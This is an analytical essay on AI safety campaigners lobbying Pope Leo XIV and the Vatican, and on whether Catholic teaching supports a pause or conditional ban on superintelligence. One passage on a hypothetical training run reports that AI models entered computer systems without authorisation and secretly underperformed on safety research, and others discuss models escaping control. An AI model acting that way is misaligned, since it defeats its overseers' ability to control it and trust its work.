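The conference met on 24 and 25 October at the headquarters of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in the Vatican Gardens. McLellan reported in The Irish Catholic that Tegmark said the Church must advocate a pause in developing AGI and superintelligence until "maybe one day someone will figure out how it can be controlled". Tegmark wanted "clear moral leadership" from the Church.

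Of the speakers McLellan quotes, only Tegmark asked the Church to help stop something. Anthony Granado, of the US bishops' conference, said AI should supplement human workers, not replace them. Taylor Black, a director at Microsoft, called AI a "fantastic opportunity" for the Church, because few people in technology think about the human person as a whole.

He returned in September 2025 with his colleague William Jones for the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, where he signed a "Global Appeal on Human Fraternity in the Age of AI", addressed to Pope Leo. *AI at the Vatican*, a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa and the musician will.i.am among the other signatories. It highlights two of the appeal's principles, that AI should remain "a tool, not an authority" and that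 human life and dignity need protection.

The signatories also wrote that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and clear public consent. The Future of Life Institute used nearly the same two conditions a month later in its Statement on Superintelligence. Paolo Benanti, the friar who advised Francis on AI, takes a similar position. The appeal was stronger than anything a Vatican department had written about AGI. But it was written by guests, like the Rome Declaration that the Nobel laureates signed ten months later, and Leo did not adopt it.

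Tegmark wanted superintelligence to need approval before release, with the burden of proof on the company. He explained this with a joke for an Italian audience. Even someone who wants to unleash "a new pasta dish" on the world, he said, must first have the benefits and harms checked, but superintelligence faces no such requirement. Medicines would have been a more accurate comparison, since regulators approve each new drug before it goes on sale but mostly just inspect restaurant kitchens.

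### The campaign to "AGI-pill" the pope

John-Clark Levin, a research lead at the inventor Ray Kurzweil's laboratory, Kurzweil Technologies, asked for less than Tegmark and was more methodical. He said his first challenge was to "AGI-pill" the Vatican, Silicon Valley slang for convincing people that AGI is a real and perhaps imminent possibility. Hart followed his attempt in *The race to AGI-pill the pope*, a December 2025 article for The Verge.

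Soon after Leo's election, Levin attended an AI ethics conference at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and met people there who shared his concern. He then assembled about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests, whom he half-jokingly called the "AI Avengers". They met online to work out how to get the Vatican's attention and explain the technology to clergy. Levin suggested that very few people belong to both the Catholic and AI safety worlds.

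Levin wanted the Vatican to accept that AGI is possible and could come soon, and to hold a formal scientific consultation on it, probably through the Pontifical Academy of Sciences or the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. Francis had consulted scientists on climate change in this way. Levin did not ask Leo to endorse a date for AGI or change any doctrine. He argued that waiting for certainty would leave no time to act against a danger that "appears to be just several years away".

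Levin also insisted that the consultation should treat AGI as a subject in itself. He said that studying it as one AI issue among many would be like trying to understand the Industrial Revolution by looking only at the spinning jenny, a machine that let one worker spin many threads at once. The comparison is good if AGI would transform every kind of work. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming would reply that there is no such transformation yet for the Church to study.

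In November 2025 Levin returned to Rome for the Builders AI Forum, a gathering of people who develop AI products for the Church. Its workshops covered subjects such as healthcare, education and robotics, so he organised a dinner and a seminar on AGI alongside them. The dinner was oversubscribed. A seminar participant offered him a spare place at a group audience with the pope that week.

Levin prepared a one-page letter that praised Leo's work on AI, asked for the consultation and offered help from AGI researchers. He also hoped to say a few memorable words to the pope. But officials merged two groups and moved them to a larger room, where they could not speak to him individually. Levin gave the letter to one of Leo's secretaries instead, and expected little more than a form reply.

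Levin was nevertheless encouraged, because everyone he had spoken to directly at the Vatican had been "quite receptive" and nobody had told him that AGI was impossible. This is weak evidence, because priests who come to a dinner about AGI are already curious about it, and Vatican officials are usually polite to visitors. Levin also found it hard to learn which AI advisers the pope trusted most.

Hart's article also understates how familiar the Vatican was with AGI. He writes that any talk of it was "notably absent" from the Church's statements. That was true of Leo's statements, but the two dicasteries had discussed AGI in *Antiqua et Nova* almost a year earlier. Since the Vatican already knew about AGI, Levin's task was to persuade the pope to do something about it.

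The encyclical appeared six months after the audience and did not mention AGI. Levin later discussed the encyclical on a podcast, whose transcript is in ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*. The other guest was Tim Hwang of the Institute for Christian Machine Intelligence.

### Cloning as a model

The Future of Life Institute works with religious communities more widely through its Traditional Religions on AI Futures Project, and employs a faith liaison for the United States, Brian Boyd, who teaches Catholic social doctrine at Notre Dame Seminary. In June 2026 the project's team brought together computer scientists, policy specialists and leaders from several faiths in Washington to discuss the encyclical. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a conversation that centred on Leo's call for "digital sobriety", a theme far from the question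 of extinction. The institute evidently discusses the Church's own themes with religious leaders as well as its own warnings.

William Jones made the institute's most developed argument to a Catholic audience in Compact, shortly before the encyclical appeared. He began with harms that the Vatican already condemned, writing that a fully autonomous weapon had killed a civilian and that chatbots had pushed users into psychosis and suicide. He presented superintelligence as the next stage of the same process, in which machines replace human agency. A reader who accepts this can oppose superintelligence without first believing a forecast about rogue machines.

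Jones then cited the taboo on human cloning as a precedent. He argued that Vatican documents and campaigns, national laws and non-binding international statements together created this taboo around the year 2000, and that it has largely restrained governments, entrepreneurs and scientists for twenty years. He thought the Church could help create a similar taboo on superintelligence, and asked Leo to pronounce the transhumanist vision evil.

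Cloning is an encouraging example because it shows that people can decline to build something they could profit from. But the Church's record on reproductive technology is mixed. In 1987 the Vatican's doctrinal office rejected both human cloning and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in *Donum Vitae*. Many governments later banned human cloning, but IVF, which far more people wanted, has led to the birth of more than ten million children.

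Superintelligence resembles IVF in that very wealthy people badly want it, and cloning in that most of the public is wary of it. Jones could reasonably say that this wariness makes a taboo possible, but he would still need to explain how to define the forbidden act. That was easy for cloning, but it is hard for a system that may differ from its permitted predecessor only in degree.

Jones also overstated how far papal teaching had already moved toward his position, because he counted *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, an advisory study by theologians, as "Magisterial teaching".

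### The meeting of 30 October 2026

The Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute described their meeting, "The Future of AI", as a dialogue between the Vatican and the scientific world. Zazoom's *IA dal Vaticano l’appello a regole e responsabilità umane* (2026), an Italian summary of a Vatican News report, places the meeting at the Casina Pio IV and lists safety, control of the technology and human dignity as the main topics. Tegmark had asked for a pause in the same building, the home of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, two years earlier. He returned as a co-organiser, and members of the Interdicasterial Commission were in the audience.

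The visitors held a small private session before they met the pope. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who built an AI company and sold it to Uber, has published his remarks from that session. The main speakers before him were Tegmark, Russell and Valérie Pisano, who has led the Montreal research institute Mila. Marcus endorsed many of Tegmark's recommendations for what "the commission", presumably the Vatican's, might propose. He agreed with Russell that the industry's current path is "untenable", and with Pisano that people wrongly treat that path as inevitable.

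The Academy also released participants' statements, quoted in Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. Russell said that the leading developers are trying to produce superhuman machines and concede that success would bring "a good chance that every human being will die". He urged people to change course "before it is too late" and build systems guaranteed to stay under control. Tegmark attacked the developers' ambitions, quoting chief executives who had predicted that AI would be in charge instead of humans and that humanity would be the first species to design its own descendants. He said the Vatican could help steer AI onto a "pro-human path".

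A pontifical academy had put a plain warning of human extinction into its own press release, but attributed it to Russell. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's president, said only that scientists, institutions and the Church share the question of how to guide AI's development so that it serves the human person. His wording implies that development will continue, while Russell thinks the present kind must stop.

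The guests also had different fears. Marcus has long doubted that large language models, on which the industry has bet, can produce general intelligence, and he thinks the current path leads to unreliable machines. Russell fears that developers will succeed and may be unable to control what they build. Both can therefore call the current path untenable. When Leo XIV received the guests afterwards, he described them in terms broad enough to cover all of their views, saying they shared "a certain sense of unease".

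### Why campaigners want the pope

Hart explains that campaigners lobby the Vatican, a tiny state without an army, because the pope has moral authority over 1.4 billion Catholics and is heard well beyond the Church. He can also spread a message through a worldwide network. Cusimano Love counts more than 1,400 universities and 230,000 schools and other educational institutions in the Catholic system. Leo is an American with a mathematics degree, which may make it easier for him to talk to AI companies. But the Church's network mostly repeats what popes have already said, so campaigners gain little from it until Leo takes up their concern himself.

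The Vatican also appeals to AI safety advocates because it is independent of the profit motive. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, says the AI developers she meets often think "only a few hundred people on Earth actually matter", meaning those who build the most advanced models and the politicians who could regulate them. In The Star's *To understand Pope Leo’s efforts on AI* (2026), she calls the encyclical a direct rebuttal of that view from an institution powerful enough to stand up for everyone else. Similarly, Christopher Olah of Anthropic asked at the encyclical's launch for critics who are outside the companies' incentives.

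Campaigners also hope the Vatican will use its diplomacy. Hart suggests that its neutrality and connections could prove decisive in mediating between the United States and China. The Vatican has mediated before, as when Francis helped the United States and Cuba restore relations in 2014. China is harder because the Holy See has diplomatic relations with Taiwan and none with Beijing, and its agreement with the Chinese government covers only the appointment of bishops. A pope could host talks, but he has less access to Beijing than many states have.

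Advocates' favourite historical precedent is *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical. *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?*, a Transformer article written before Leo XIV's encyclical appeared, credits it with helping to inspire child labour laws, shorter working hours and Europe's Christian Democratic parties. These reforms took several decades. Levin thinks AGI may be only a few years away, and if he is right, an encyclical that took as long to have an effect would come too late. For people who share his forecast, papal influence is useful only where it can work quickly, such as through a summit, a phone call to a president or a statement that leads the news.

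### What they asked for and what they got

The clearest way to look for influence is to set each request beside what the Vatican published or did afterwards.

| Request | What came afterwards |
|---|---|
| Tegmark, October 2024: advocate a pause on AGI and superintelligence | *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) discusses AGI and takes existential risk from AI weapons seriously, but asks for no pause |
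| Fraternity appeal, September 2025: keep AI a tool; no superintelligence without scientific agreement and public consent | Leo teaches that machines are "tools, not persons"; his encyclical does not mention superintelligence |
| Levin, November 2025: a scientific consultation on AGI as a subject in itself | A commission to coordinate Vatican work on AI, and a one-day dialogue on AI in general |
| Jones, before the encyclical: condemn the transhumanist vision and help make superintelligence taboo | Leo criticises transhumanism in paragraphs 115 to 117, without mentioning superintelligence |
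| Russell, October 2026: turn aside from the path to superhuman machines | Leo says the same day that a reliable system is worth more than a powerful one nobody can adequately control |

Most of the requests that match later Vatican texts agreed with what the Church already taught. The dicasteries had called generative AI a tool, not a person, eight months before the fraternity appeal. The International Theological Commission had attacked transhumanism before Jones asked Leo to do so. Campaigners also made two requests that would have been new, a pause on AGI and a taboo on superintelligence. Leo's encyclical did not explicitly endorse either, though it did ask for a slower pace.

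Timing makes some other claims of influence doubtful. *Antiqua et Nova* came out three months after Tegmark's speech, but the Vatican had probably done most of the drafting before he spoke, since two departments had to agree on a long doctrinal text and Francis approved it in mid-January. Leo's speech of 30 October closely matches what Russell and Pisano said that morning. He told them that AI's future is not predetermined, which was Pisano's theme. But he was reading a prepared text and cited his encyclical for the point, so he cannot have got it from her that day. The organisers may have sent ideas to the Vatican beforehand.

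The Vatican may sometimes agree with AI safety advocates without having been persuaded by them. Wysocki (2026) notes in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that Leo was talking about a pause long before the alarm of that September.

The strongest evidence that campaigners influenced Leo is his answer on the plane from France, in which he deferred to "many of the experts, specialists in AI", according to The Straits Times. Campaigners had spent two years trying to bring such experts to his attention. But the experts' warnings were on the front pages that month, so he could have read them in the newspapers without Levin's letter.

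It is easier to show that the campaign gained access. In November 2025 an advocate was lucky to hand a page to a secretary. Eleven months later a pontifical academy was co-organising a meeting with the Future of Life Institute, and its guests were sitting a few feet from the pope. Levin had asked for a consultation, and a meeting between scientists and the Vatican's AI commission could at least lead to one.

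### Companies and campaigners in the same queue

AI companies want the Church's approval too. Wachtel thinks the Minerva Dialogues could help Silicon Valley's leaders repair a "dismal reputation" by showing that they take ethics seriously. He calls a photograph with Francis a rite of passage for technology executives, and adds that the Church also has an image problem. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a voluntary framework that Francis promoted. Levin told Hart that large companies had been "flooding into the Vatican" to win the pope's support for their priorities. Hart found this credible but hard to verify, because such meetings are secret.

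The two groups also overlap. Taylor Black, who spoke at the 2024 conference as a Microsoft executive, now also directs the AI institute at the Catholic University of America. He told reporters that the encyclical would make people who work on AI ask what it means to be human, according to Fortune (2026). Levin warns the Vatican about AGI while working for Kurzweil, who looks forward to merging with machines, a view close to the transhumanism the Church criticises. Because of these connections, a Vatican official cannot judge advice just by asking whether the adviser has ties to the industry, though the connections do not show that either man is insincere.

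Campaigners also have an interest in how people read the pope. *Pope Leo XIV on AI*, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter on the encyclical, announced the text with the line "Humanity must never be replaced or surpassed", directly below an item about the institute's own programme of "tools, not replacements". Someone who saw only the headline might think Leo had written about superintelligence. Boyd, the institute's faith liaison, was more careful when he told The Verge that the encyclical was "more of a call to arms than a specific set of marching orders".

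CSIS goes further and treats the campaigners as a rich lobby. It complains in a commentary that organisations aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, have put billions of dollars into preventing a hypothetical rogue superintelligence. The amount spent is not evidence of how serious the danger is, but the complaint is a fair reminder that people who do not sell AI may depend on donors who share their fears, and that a papal endorsement would help them raise money.

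A company can benefit from appearing beside the pope even if he criticises it, because the picture suggests that the company listens. Olah's presence at the launch gave Anthropic this advantage, whatever his motives. Campaigners, by contrast, achieve very little by appearing beside the pope unless they get a change in policy.

The Vatican also chooses whom it meets. At the launch, Leo XIV (2026) thanked Olah for "accepting our invitation", and five months later the Academy heard from the companies' critics. By meeting both sides, the Vatican keeps its independence and learns more than it would from either alone. The risk is that each side gains publicity while the Church never has to say which of them is right. The kind of consultation Levin proposed would make it harder for the Church to avoid that question, because the scientists would have to publish an answer.

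## Does Catholic teaching support a pause or a ban on superintelligence?

Campaigners have asked the Vatican to back a pause, a prohibition and a taboo on superintelligence, often without distinguishing between them. Catholic teaching supports some of these much better than others.

### Four positions

Slower adoption means companies keep developing AI but release it more gradually, and schools, hospitals and governments take longer to start using it. In a pause, developers stop training more capable systems for an agreed time. A conditional prohibition lasts until someone shows that the technology is safe, while a permanent ban would remain even then.

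When a six-month pause ends, developers may resume work unless someone persuades governments to extend it. A conditional prohibition puts the burden on developers, who may not proceed until they have justified doing so. By this definition, Tegmark asked the Church for a conditional prohibition in 2024, since he wanted it to last until someone worked out how to control the machines, though the press called it a pause.

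| Position | When it ends | Support in Vatican texts |
|---|---|---|
| Slower adoption | No fixed point | Yes, in paragraph 106 of *Magnifica humanitas* |
| Pause in development | On an agreed date | None |
| Conditional prohibition | When someone shows that the technology is safe | None for superintelligence, but *Laudato si’* has a similar rule for projects that threaten the environment |
| Permanent ban | Never | None for superintelligence, but the Vatican wants one for autonomous weapons and human cloning |

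Several writers, including Wysocki, have nevertheless linked Leo with a pause. An Associated Press report in the Chicago Sun-Times says he called in the encyclical for "a slowdown of the technology", which fairly summarizes paragraph 106. The campaign group PauseAI borrowed his phrase about disarmament for the title of *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, which urges citizens to demand a pause and to sign a statement calling for a prohibition.

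Leo asked for a slower pace, which is less than a pause or a ban. A company that released one new model a year instead of four would satisfy that request, and might still build superintelligence a few years later. Some leaders of the top AI companies now ask for about the same. Christian (2026), in *Experts*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all urged a slowdown by late September, and that close to 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

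### The burden of proof

Paragraph 186 of *Laudato si’*, Francis's encyclical on the environment, is the most useful Catholic text for anyone who wants more than a slowdown. It quotes the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. Under that principle, where damage may be serious or irreversible, nobody may use scientific uncertainty as a pretext for postponing cost-effective protection. Francis went further, writing that if "objective information" suggests that a project may do serious and irreversible damage, people should halt or modify it "even in the absence of indisputable proof". Its promoters must then bring "objective and conclusive demonstrations" that it will not cause serious harm.

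Francis wanted to protect people who have little ability to gather evidence themselves. Almost everyone is in that position with advanced AI, since the companies own the models and decide who may examine them. He also wrote, in paragraph 183 of *Laudato Si'*, that assessment should be part of a project from the beginning and free of economic and political pressure. For AI this would mean assessing a model before training as well as before release, because by the time a company tests a finished model, it has already paid for it and wants to sell it.

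The Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace had been more guarded about precaution in its 2004 *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church*. Paragraph 469, in the chapter on the environment, describes the precautionary principle as a set of guidelines for managing uncertainty. Authorities may make temporary decisions, proportionate to the measures they already take against other risks, and revise them as facts emerge. They should decide openly and compare the risks and benefits of every option, including not intervening. The council accepted that science cannot quickly establish "the absence of risk", but it did not reverse the burden of proof.

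Francis's version carries more authority because he put it in an encyclical. Neither text mentions AI. But Francis meant his rule to protect the environment and "those who inhabit it". A Catholic who would apply the rule to a chemical plant needs a reason not to apply it to a technology that some of its developers think could kill everyone.

### A proposed training run

Suppose a company wants to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one, and expects the new model to speed up medical research. Four equally qualified experts estimate the chance that it will escape control and kill everyone at 0%, 0.01%, 1% and 20%.

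If the critics had to prove the danger, the company could go ahead, because they can't prove it. Under paragraph 186, a government would first ask whether objective information points to serious and irreversible damage. A hunch or mere disagreement among experts would not qualify, but the behaviour of earlier models might. Developers reported in 2026 that real models had entered computer systems without authorisation and had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. If the company's last model had done such things, the worried experts' case would rest on more than speculation.

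The company would then have to demonstrate that the run was safe. Nobody yet knows how to do that conclusively, so under Francis's rule the company would have to halt or modify the project. It might train the model in stages on isolated machines, with outside inspectors able to stop the work at any point. That would help only if the inspectors could recognise a dangerous model before it could do harm, and the four experts would probably also disagree about whether they could.

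The *Compendium* calls for a comparison. Suppose that waiting two years would halve the danger but delay treatments that would have saved two million lives. With about eight billion people alive, the sums look like this:

| Estimated chance of extinction | Expected deaths avoided by waiting | Deaths caused by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 2 million |
| 1% | 40 million | 2 million |
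| 20% | 800 million | 2 million |

On these invented figures, waiting is better if the chance is above one in 2,000, or 0.05%. The four estimates average about 5%, and still about 0.3% without the most worried expert, so a government that gave each expert equal weight would wait. The *Compendium* also teaches that people have obligations to future generations, and extinction would prevent any from existing, so a Catholic should probably set the threshold lower still.

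A government that trusted only the two least worried experts would let the run proceed, and it cannot work out whom to trust by arithmetic. Francis's rule helps here because it settles who bears the burden of proof. Its obvious weakness is that a government that applied it to every invention would approve very few, since nobody can conclusively show that a new vaccine is harmless. But a vaccine trial can begin with a few dozen volunteers, and a bad result harms only them. If an uncontrollable system could kill everyone, its makers could not limit the harm in this way.

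### Decisions that people may not hand over

Precaution can justify prohibiting a technology only until someone shows that it is safe. The Vatican's rule against delegating certain decisions is stricter. Its best-known application, stated in the headline of Dyos (2025), *The Catholic Church condemns the use of AI in war*, is that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. This rule applies however accurate the weapon is, but it allows very capable machines as long as people make the lethal decisions.

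Catholic teaching also denies that technical power gives anyone a right to govern. Francis complained in *Laudato si’* that some economic sectors have more power than states, and wrote that local people should have "a special place at the table" when a project may affect them. By the same reasoning, everyone should have a say in a project that could kill people anywhere. A company that knows how to build superintelligence therefore has no right to decide for everyone that the risk is worth taking. This is an argument for public consent, which is separate from safety because the public could agree to something reckless, and a company could build something safe without asking anyone.

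### Benanti's argument and the Statement on Superintelligence

Paolo Benanti has advised the Vatican on AI and served on the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body, according to Zeale, a Catholic news site. In his essay on superintelligence, he starts from the difference between human intelligence, which he connects with the soul, and computation, and concludes that people must keep AI as a tool and never let it become "a master". He calls it "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems or to hand them too many critical decisions. He therefore argues that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is a broad, verified scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and clear public consent. He wants binding treaties and "red lines", enforced by independent oversight.

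Leo's teaching does not go this far. He reserves certain decisions for human beings, and Benanti adds that people must not build a machine likely to take those decisions from them. Benanti's argument depends less on the soul than he suggests, because an atheist worried about control could accept both of his conditions.

Benanti's position is also milder than some of his allies have implied. William Jones wrote in Compact that Benanti had made clear "we must not proceed in building superintelligence". But Benanti's only permanent objection is to machines that nobody can control. He would let developers build superintelligence once they had met his conditions, and he leaves it to scientists to say whether anything so capable could remain a tool. The essay's headline, "How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence", is also misleading, because Benanti is an adviser and cannot speak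 for the Magisterium.

His two conditions are nearly identical to those in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by another campaign group.

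The signatories object to development, not just release. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described a ban lasting until the technology "can be deployed safely". A ban on those terms would let a company train a superintelligent system and keep it in the laboratory, which would do little to reassure anyone who expects such a system to escape.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists Benanti among the signatories as "Papal AI Advisor". Another Catholic signatory is Steve Bannon, formerly President Trump's strategist and a fierce critic of Pope Francis, so the call evidently has support from Catholics who agree on little else.

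Stuart Russell, who also signed, said that the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The proposal is conditional, as he says, but no developer could meet its conditions today, so for now it would have the same effect as a ban.

The second condition is less clear, because the signatories do not say whose consent counts or how to measure it. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark concluded from the 5% figure that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because someone can want more regulation and still want to win the race.

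### Three precedents

Campaigners often point to occasions when the Church opposed a technology. The case closest to AI is lethal autonomous weapons, which the Church has opposed since at least 2013, according to Jones. It later called for a worldwide moratorium on them. In a July 2024 message to religious leaders meeting in Hiroshima, Francis asked them to press jointly for a ban, as USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* reports.

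Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, in a forum that works by consensus, so a few military powers can block any treaty. In December 2024, 166 states voted at the UN General Assembly for more talks. Leo was still asking for concrete steps towards a ban in October 2026. The Vatican has helped keep the subject on the agenda, but armies have continued to develop the weapons. Superintelligence would be harder to ban, because it is harder to describe than a weapon that picks its own targets.

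Tegmark prefers the example of human cloning. "You could have made so much money on human cloning," he said at the Vatican in 2024, according to Catholic News Service, adding that the Church opposed it and that "it's illegal everywhere". That last claim is wrong, since the United States, for example, has no federal law against it. It is also unclear whether cloning would have made much money, since few people wanted to be cloned and the technique often produced sick or dying animals. Still, nobody is known to have cloned a human baby, probably partly because of the taboo Jones describes.

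The Holy See's diplomacy on human cloning is a less encouraging precedent. Nearly every government opposed cloning babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against it. The Holy See and its allies, including the United States, wanted the treaty to forbid cloning embryos for research as well, but several countries with active research programmes refused. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The Holy See sought the wider ban on principle, because it regards destroying an embryo as killing. But its insistence helped prevent a binding treaty against cloning babies. Campaigners who asked governments to prohibit all general-purpose AI could make the same mistake.

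Francis's own proposal, a binding international treaty on AI, has had the least effect. In September 2025, First Things' *Why the Catholic Church’s Voice on AI Could Be the Most Consequential* noted the Vatican's call for such a treaty and said of the outcome, "Time will tell". The closest existing agreement is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Holy See took part in the negotiations as an observer, but they began before Francis made his appeal. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable AI systems may become.

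The Church opposed cloning and autonomous weapons because it thought them wrong in themselves. Most people who want to stop superintelligence object instead that it is too dangerous. The precedents of cloning and autonomous weapons would best fit a permanent ban, while the arguments from precaution and consent support only a conditional one.

### The case against stopping

Catholics also have religious reasons to want AI to advance. The *Compendium* teaches that the results of science and technology are in themselves positive, and quotes the Second Vatican Council's view that human achievements are a sign of God's grace. It says technology could be "a priceless tool" against hunger and disease. In *Message of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, Leo XIV (2026) told a UN conference in July that his encyclical grew partly out of listening to scientists whose technologies could relieve "immense suffering".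 If a child dies of a cancer that a banned system might have cured, the parents have a serious complaint against the ban.

Supporters of the Statement answer that controllable tools built for particular tasks can provide the medicines. This may be true of many diseases, but a system able to find a cure for Alzheimer's by itself might need much of the general ability that the signatories want to forbid. A better answer is that the duty to heal has limits. Catholic medical ethics does not let doctors run a dangerous experiment on people who have not consented, even if the results would save many others, and building superintelligence could be an experiment on everyone. Francis also denied that precaution means opposing innovation, but he objected to making profit the only criterion.

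A prohibition could also increase the danger if careful companies stopped and careless ones continued and took the lead. President Trump often warns that the United States must stay ahead of China, and he told the UN in September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in".

Saint Paul rejected doing evil so that good may come, so if building superintelligence were wrong in itself, a rival's plans would not excuse it. But if it is wrong because it is too dangerous, rivals' plans matter, because stopping alone may not make anyone safer. People who argue from risk must take this objection seriously, as Benanti does when he demands binding treaties. Agreement will be difficult because, as the Rome Declaration signed by the Nobel laureates in July warns, according to Religion Watch, the concentration of AI in a few states and corporations gives them weak incentives to cooperate.

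Popes have no special expertise in forecasting what AI will do. Francis wrote in paragraph 188 of *Laudato si’* that the Church "does not presume to settle scientific questions or to replace politics". Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, told Christian that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should respect their judgement. But those people disagree with one another, so a pope who wanted to defer to them would still have to decide which ones to believe.

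A conditional prohibition partly avoids this problem. When Francis wrote about climate change, he could rely on a solid scientific consensus that the planet was warming. There is no such consensus that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but the Statement does not need one. It requires a consensus that superintelligence would be safe, and nobody claims that scientists have reached it. Leo could endorse this first condition without making any prediction. He would only have to judge that the evidence of serious and irreversible danger is strong enough to shift the burden of proof onto the companies. That would be a prudential judgement, which Catholics could dispute. His remark on the plane that the experts' concerns "should be taken seriously" comes close to that judgement, but he has not yet said that the companies must prove their systems safe before they build them.

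## How do Catholic thinkers judge the Vatican's treatment of extinction risk?

Few Catholic commentators have complained that Leo left human extinction out of *Magnifica humanitas*. Most who praised the encyclical wrote about work, truth and war, as he did. Some people who speak to Catholic audiences wanted more about AGI, while at least one Catholic writer values the encyclical as an answer to apocalyptic talk. Their disagreement raises an older Christian question about whether human beings could destroy themselves before God ends history.

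### Present harms first

Brian Patrick Green, a Santa Clara ethicist who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, and his colleague Nicholas Hayes-Mota welcomed the encyclical. In AI and Faith's *Pope Leo XIV Is the Moral Leader We Need on AI*, they list what it treats as at risk: labour, people's ability to know the truth, relationships, politics, the environment and "the dignity of human existence itself". They add that there are innumerable other risks but do not name extinction.

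Green also takes the larger danger seriously. In the Council on Foreign Relations' July 2026 webinar, *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*, he said that some people call AI the "final exam", because humanity now has to learn to be ethical and "not destroy ourselves". When a bishop asked what would make lawmakers act before it was too late, Green mentioned nuclear security, then turned to "more mundane things", above all protecting children and keeping schools working. Legislators could agree on those steps now. But if AI is a final exam, most of the preparation should go towards preventing mistakes that could destroy humanity.

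Rowlands, in *How the Pope took on AI*, places the encyclical she helped to launch closest to a "prudential middle". Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame and a member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, helped to organise a Vatican conference in October 2025. According to Turner, in *Pope Leo's AI Moment*, its organisers also sought a middle way, between the belief that technology will solve every moral problem and the claim that it will lead to human extinction. The participants' closing statement did ask that AI remain "under human control".

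Taking a middle way is a poor rule for estimating a danger, though it is a good one for choosing speakers. If one engineer says a bridge is sound and another says it will collapse, a position halfway between them doesn't help anyone decide whether to cross. Aquinas counted foresight and caution among the parts of prudence, so a prudent person would examine the claim about extinction before deciding how much to distance themselves from it.

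Other Catholics think readers expect the wrong kind of document. Barron, an American bishop and the founder of Word on Fire, says in *Pope Leo sees AI age clearly, warns must save souls* that it would be regrettable to reduce the text to "the AI encyclical". Sister Susan Francois, who helps lead a congregation of nuns, told The Verge that the encyclical is about protecting the human person and "not about AI". They are partly right, since Leo devotes whole chapters to general social doctrine, but a letter about safeguarding the human person could still have mentioned the risk of human extinction.

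In a May 2025 essay, Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, admired how the earlier *Antiqua et Nova* describes human beings as bodily and social creatures, but regretted that it did not address global regulation, even in its passages on war. He asked how the public could gain control of a technology that a few companies own. He did not raise extinction, though anyone who fears it has even more reason to want an answer to his question.

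Matthew Harvey Sanders runs Longbeard, the company behind the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI. In November 2026, weeks after warnings of extinction had been front-page news, he named the three main problems that AI poses for the Church: chatbots that feign affection, systems with a built-in worldview and the rise of forgery (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). Extinction was not on his list, but he was talking about the Church, so these need not be his greatest fears for humanity. He also sells the technology, which he thinks could be one of history's greatest means of spreading the faith.

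### Wanting more about AGI

Benanti has argued that AI must never become humanity's master, but most of the pressure for more attention to AGI has come from campaigners. William Jones of the Future of Life Institute complained in Compact, shortly before the encyclical, that the Holy See had placed "little emphasis" on catastrophic risks. In a Catholic Futurist podcast episode recorded earlier, *Can the Pope stop the AI arms race?*, he urged people to ask whether they want superintelligence to exist, even if they think it is years away. That question suits the Church because the answer depends more on a view of human life than on a forecast.

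John-Clark Levin, another guest, said a future AI system might find a genetic sequence for a virus that both spreads easily and kills many of those it infects. Natural viruses tend to do only one or the other. As a rare natural example of both, he cited an epidemic in 1545 that killed about 80% of the people in what is now Mexico. A Catholic who finds AI takeover fanciful could still worry about this danger, because it doesn't require an AI to go rogue.

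The third guest, the bioethicist Michael Baggot, seems to have said more about catastrophe before the encyclical than after it. On the podcast he feared that good people would rush to build autonomous weapons because a rival might get them first, which he called "a kind of existential gamble". He added that even if humanity avoided destroying itself with weapons, chatbots could lull people into toxic relationships with machines. In June 2026 he spent an hour explaining the encyclical in *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, an episode of the American radio programme On Point. Extinction did not come up, though he discussed weapons, work and the hidden labourers who mine minerals and label violent images. He also defended Leo's teaching on grace, saying that transhumanists are "settling for too little".

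His hosts chose the questions, and he still spoke strongly about weapons. But people explaining an encyclical naturally talk about what is in it, so Leo's interpreters have probably been silent about extinction because he has.

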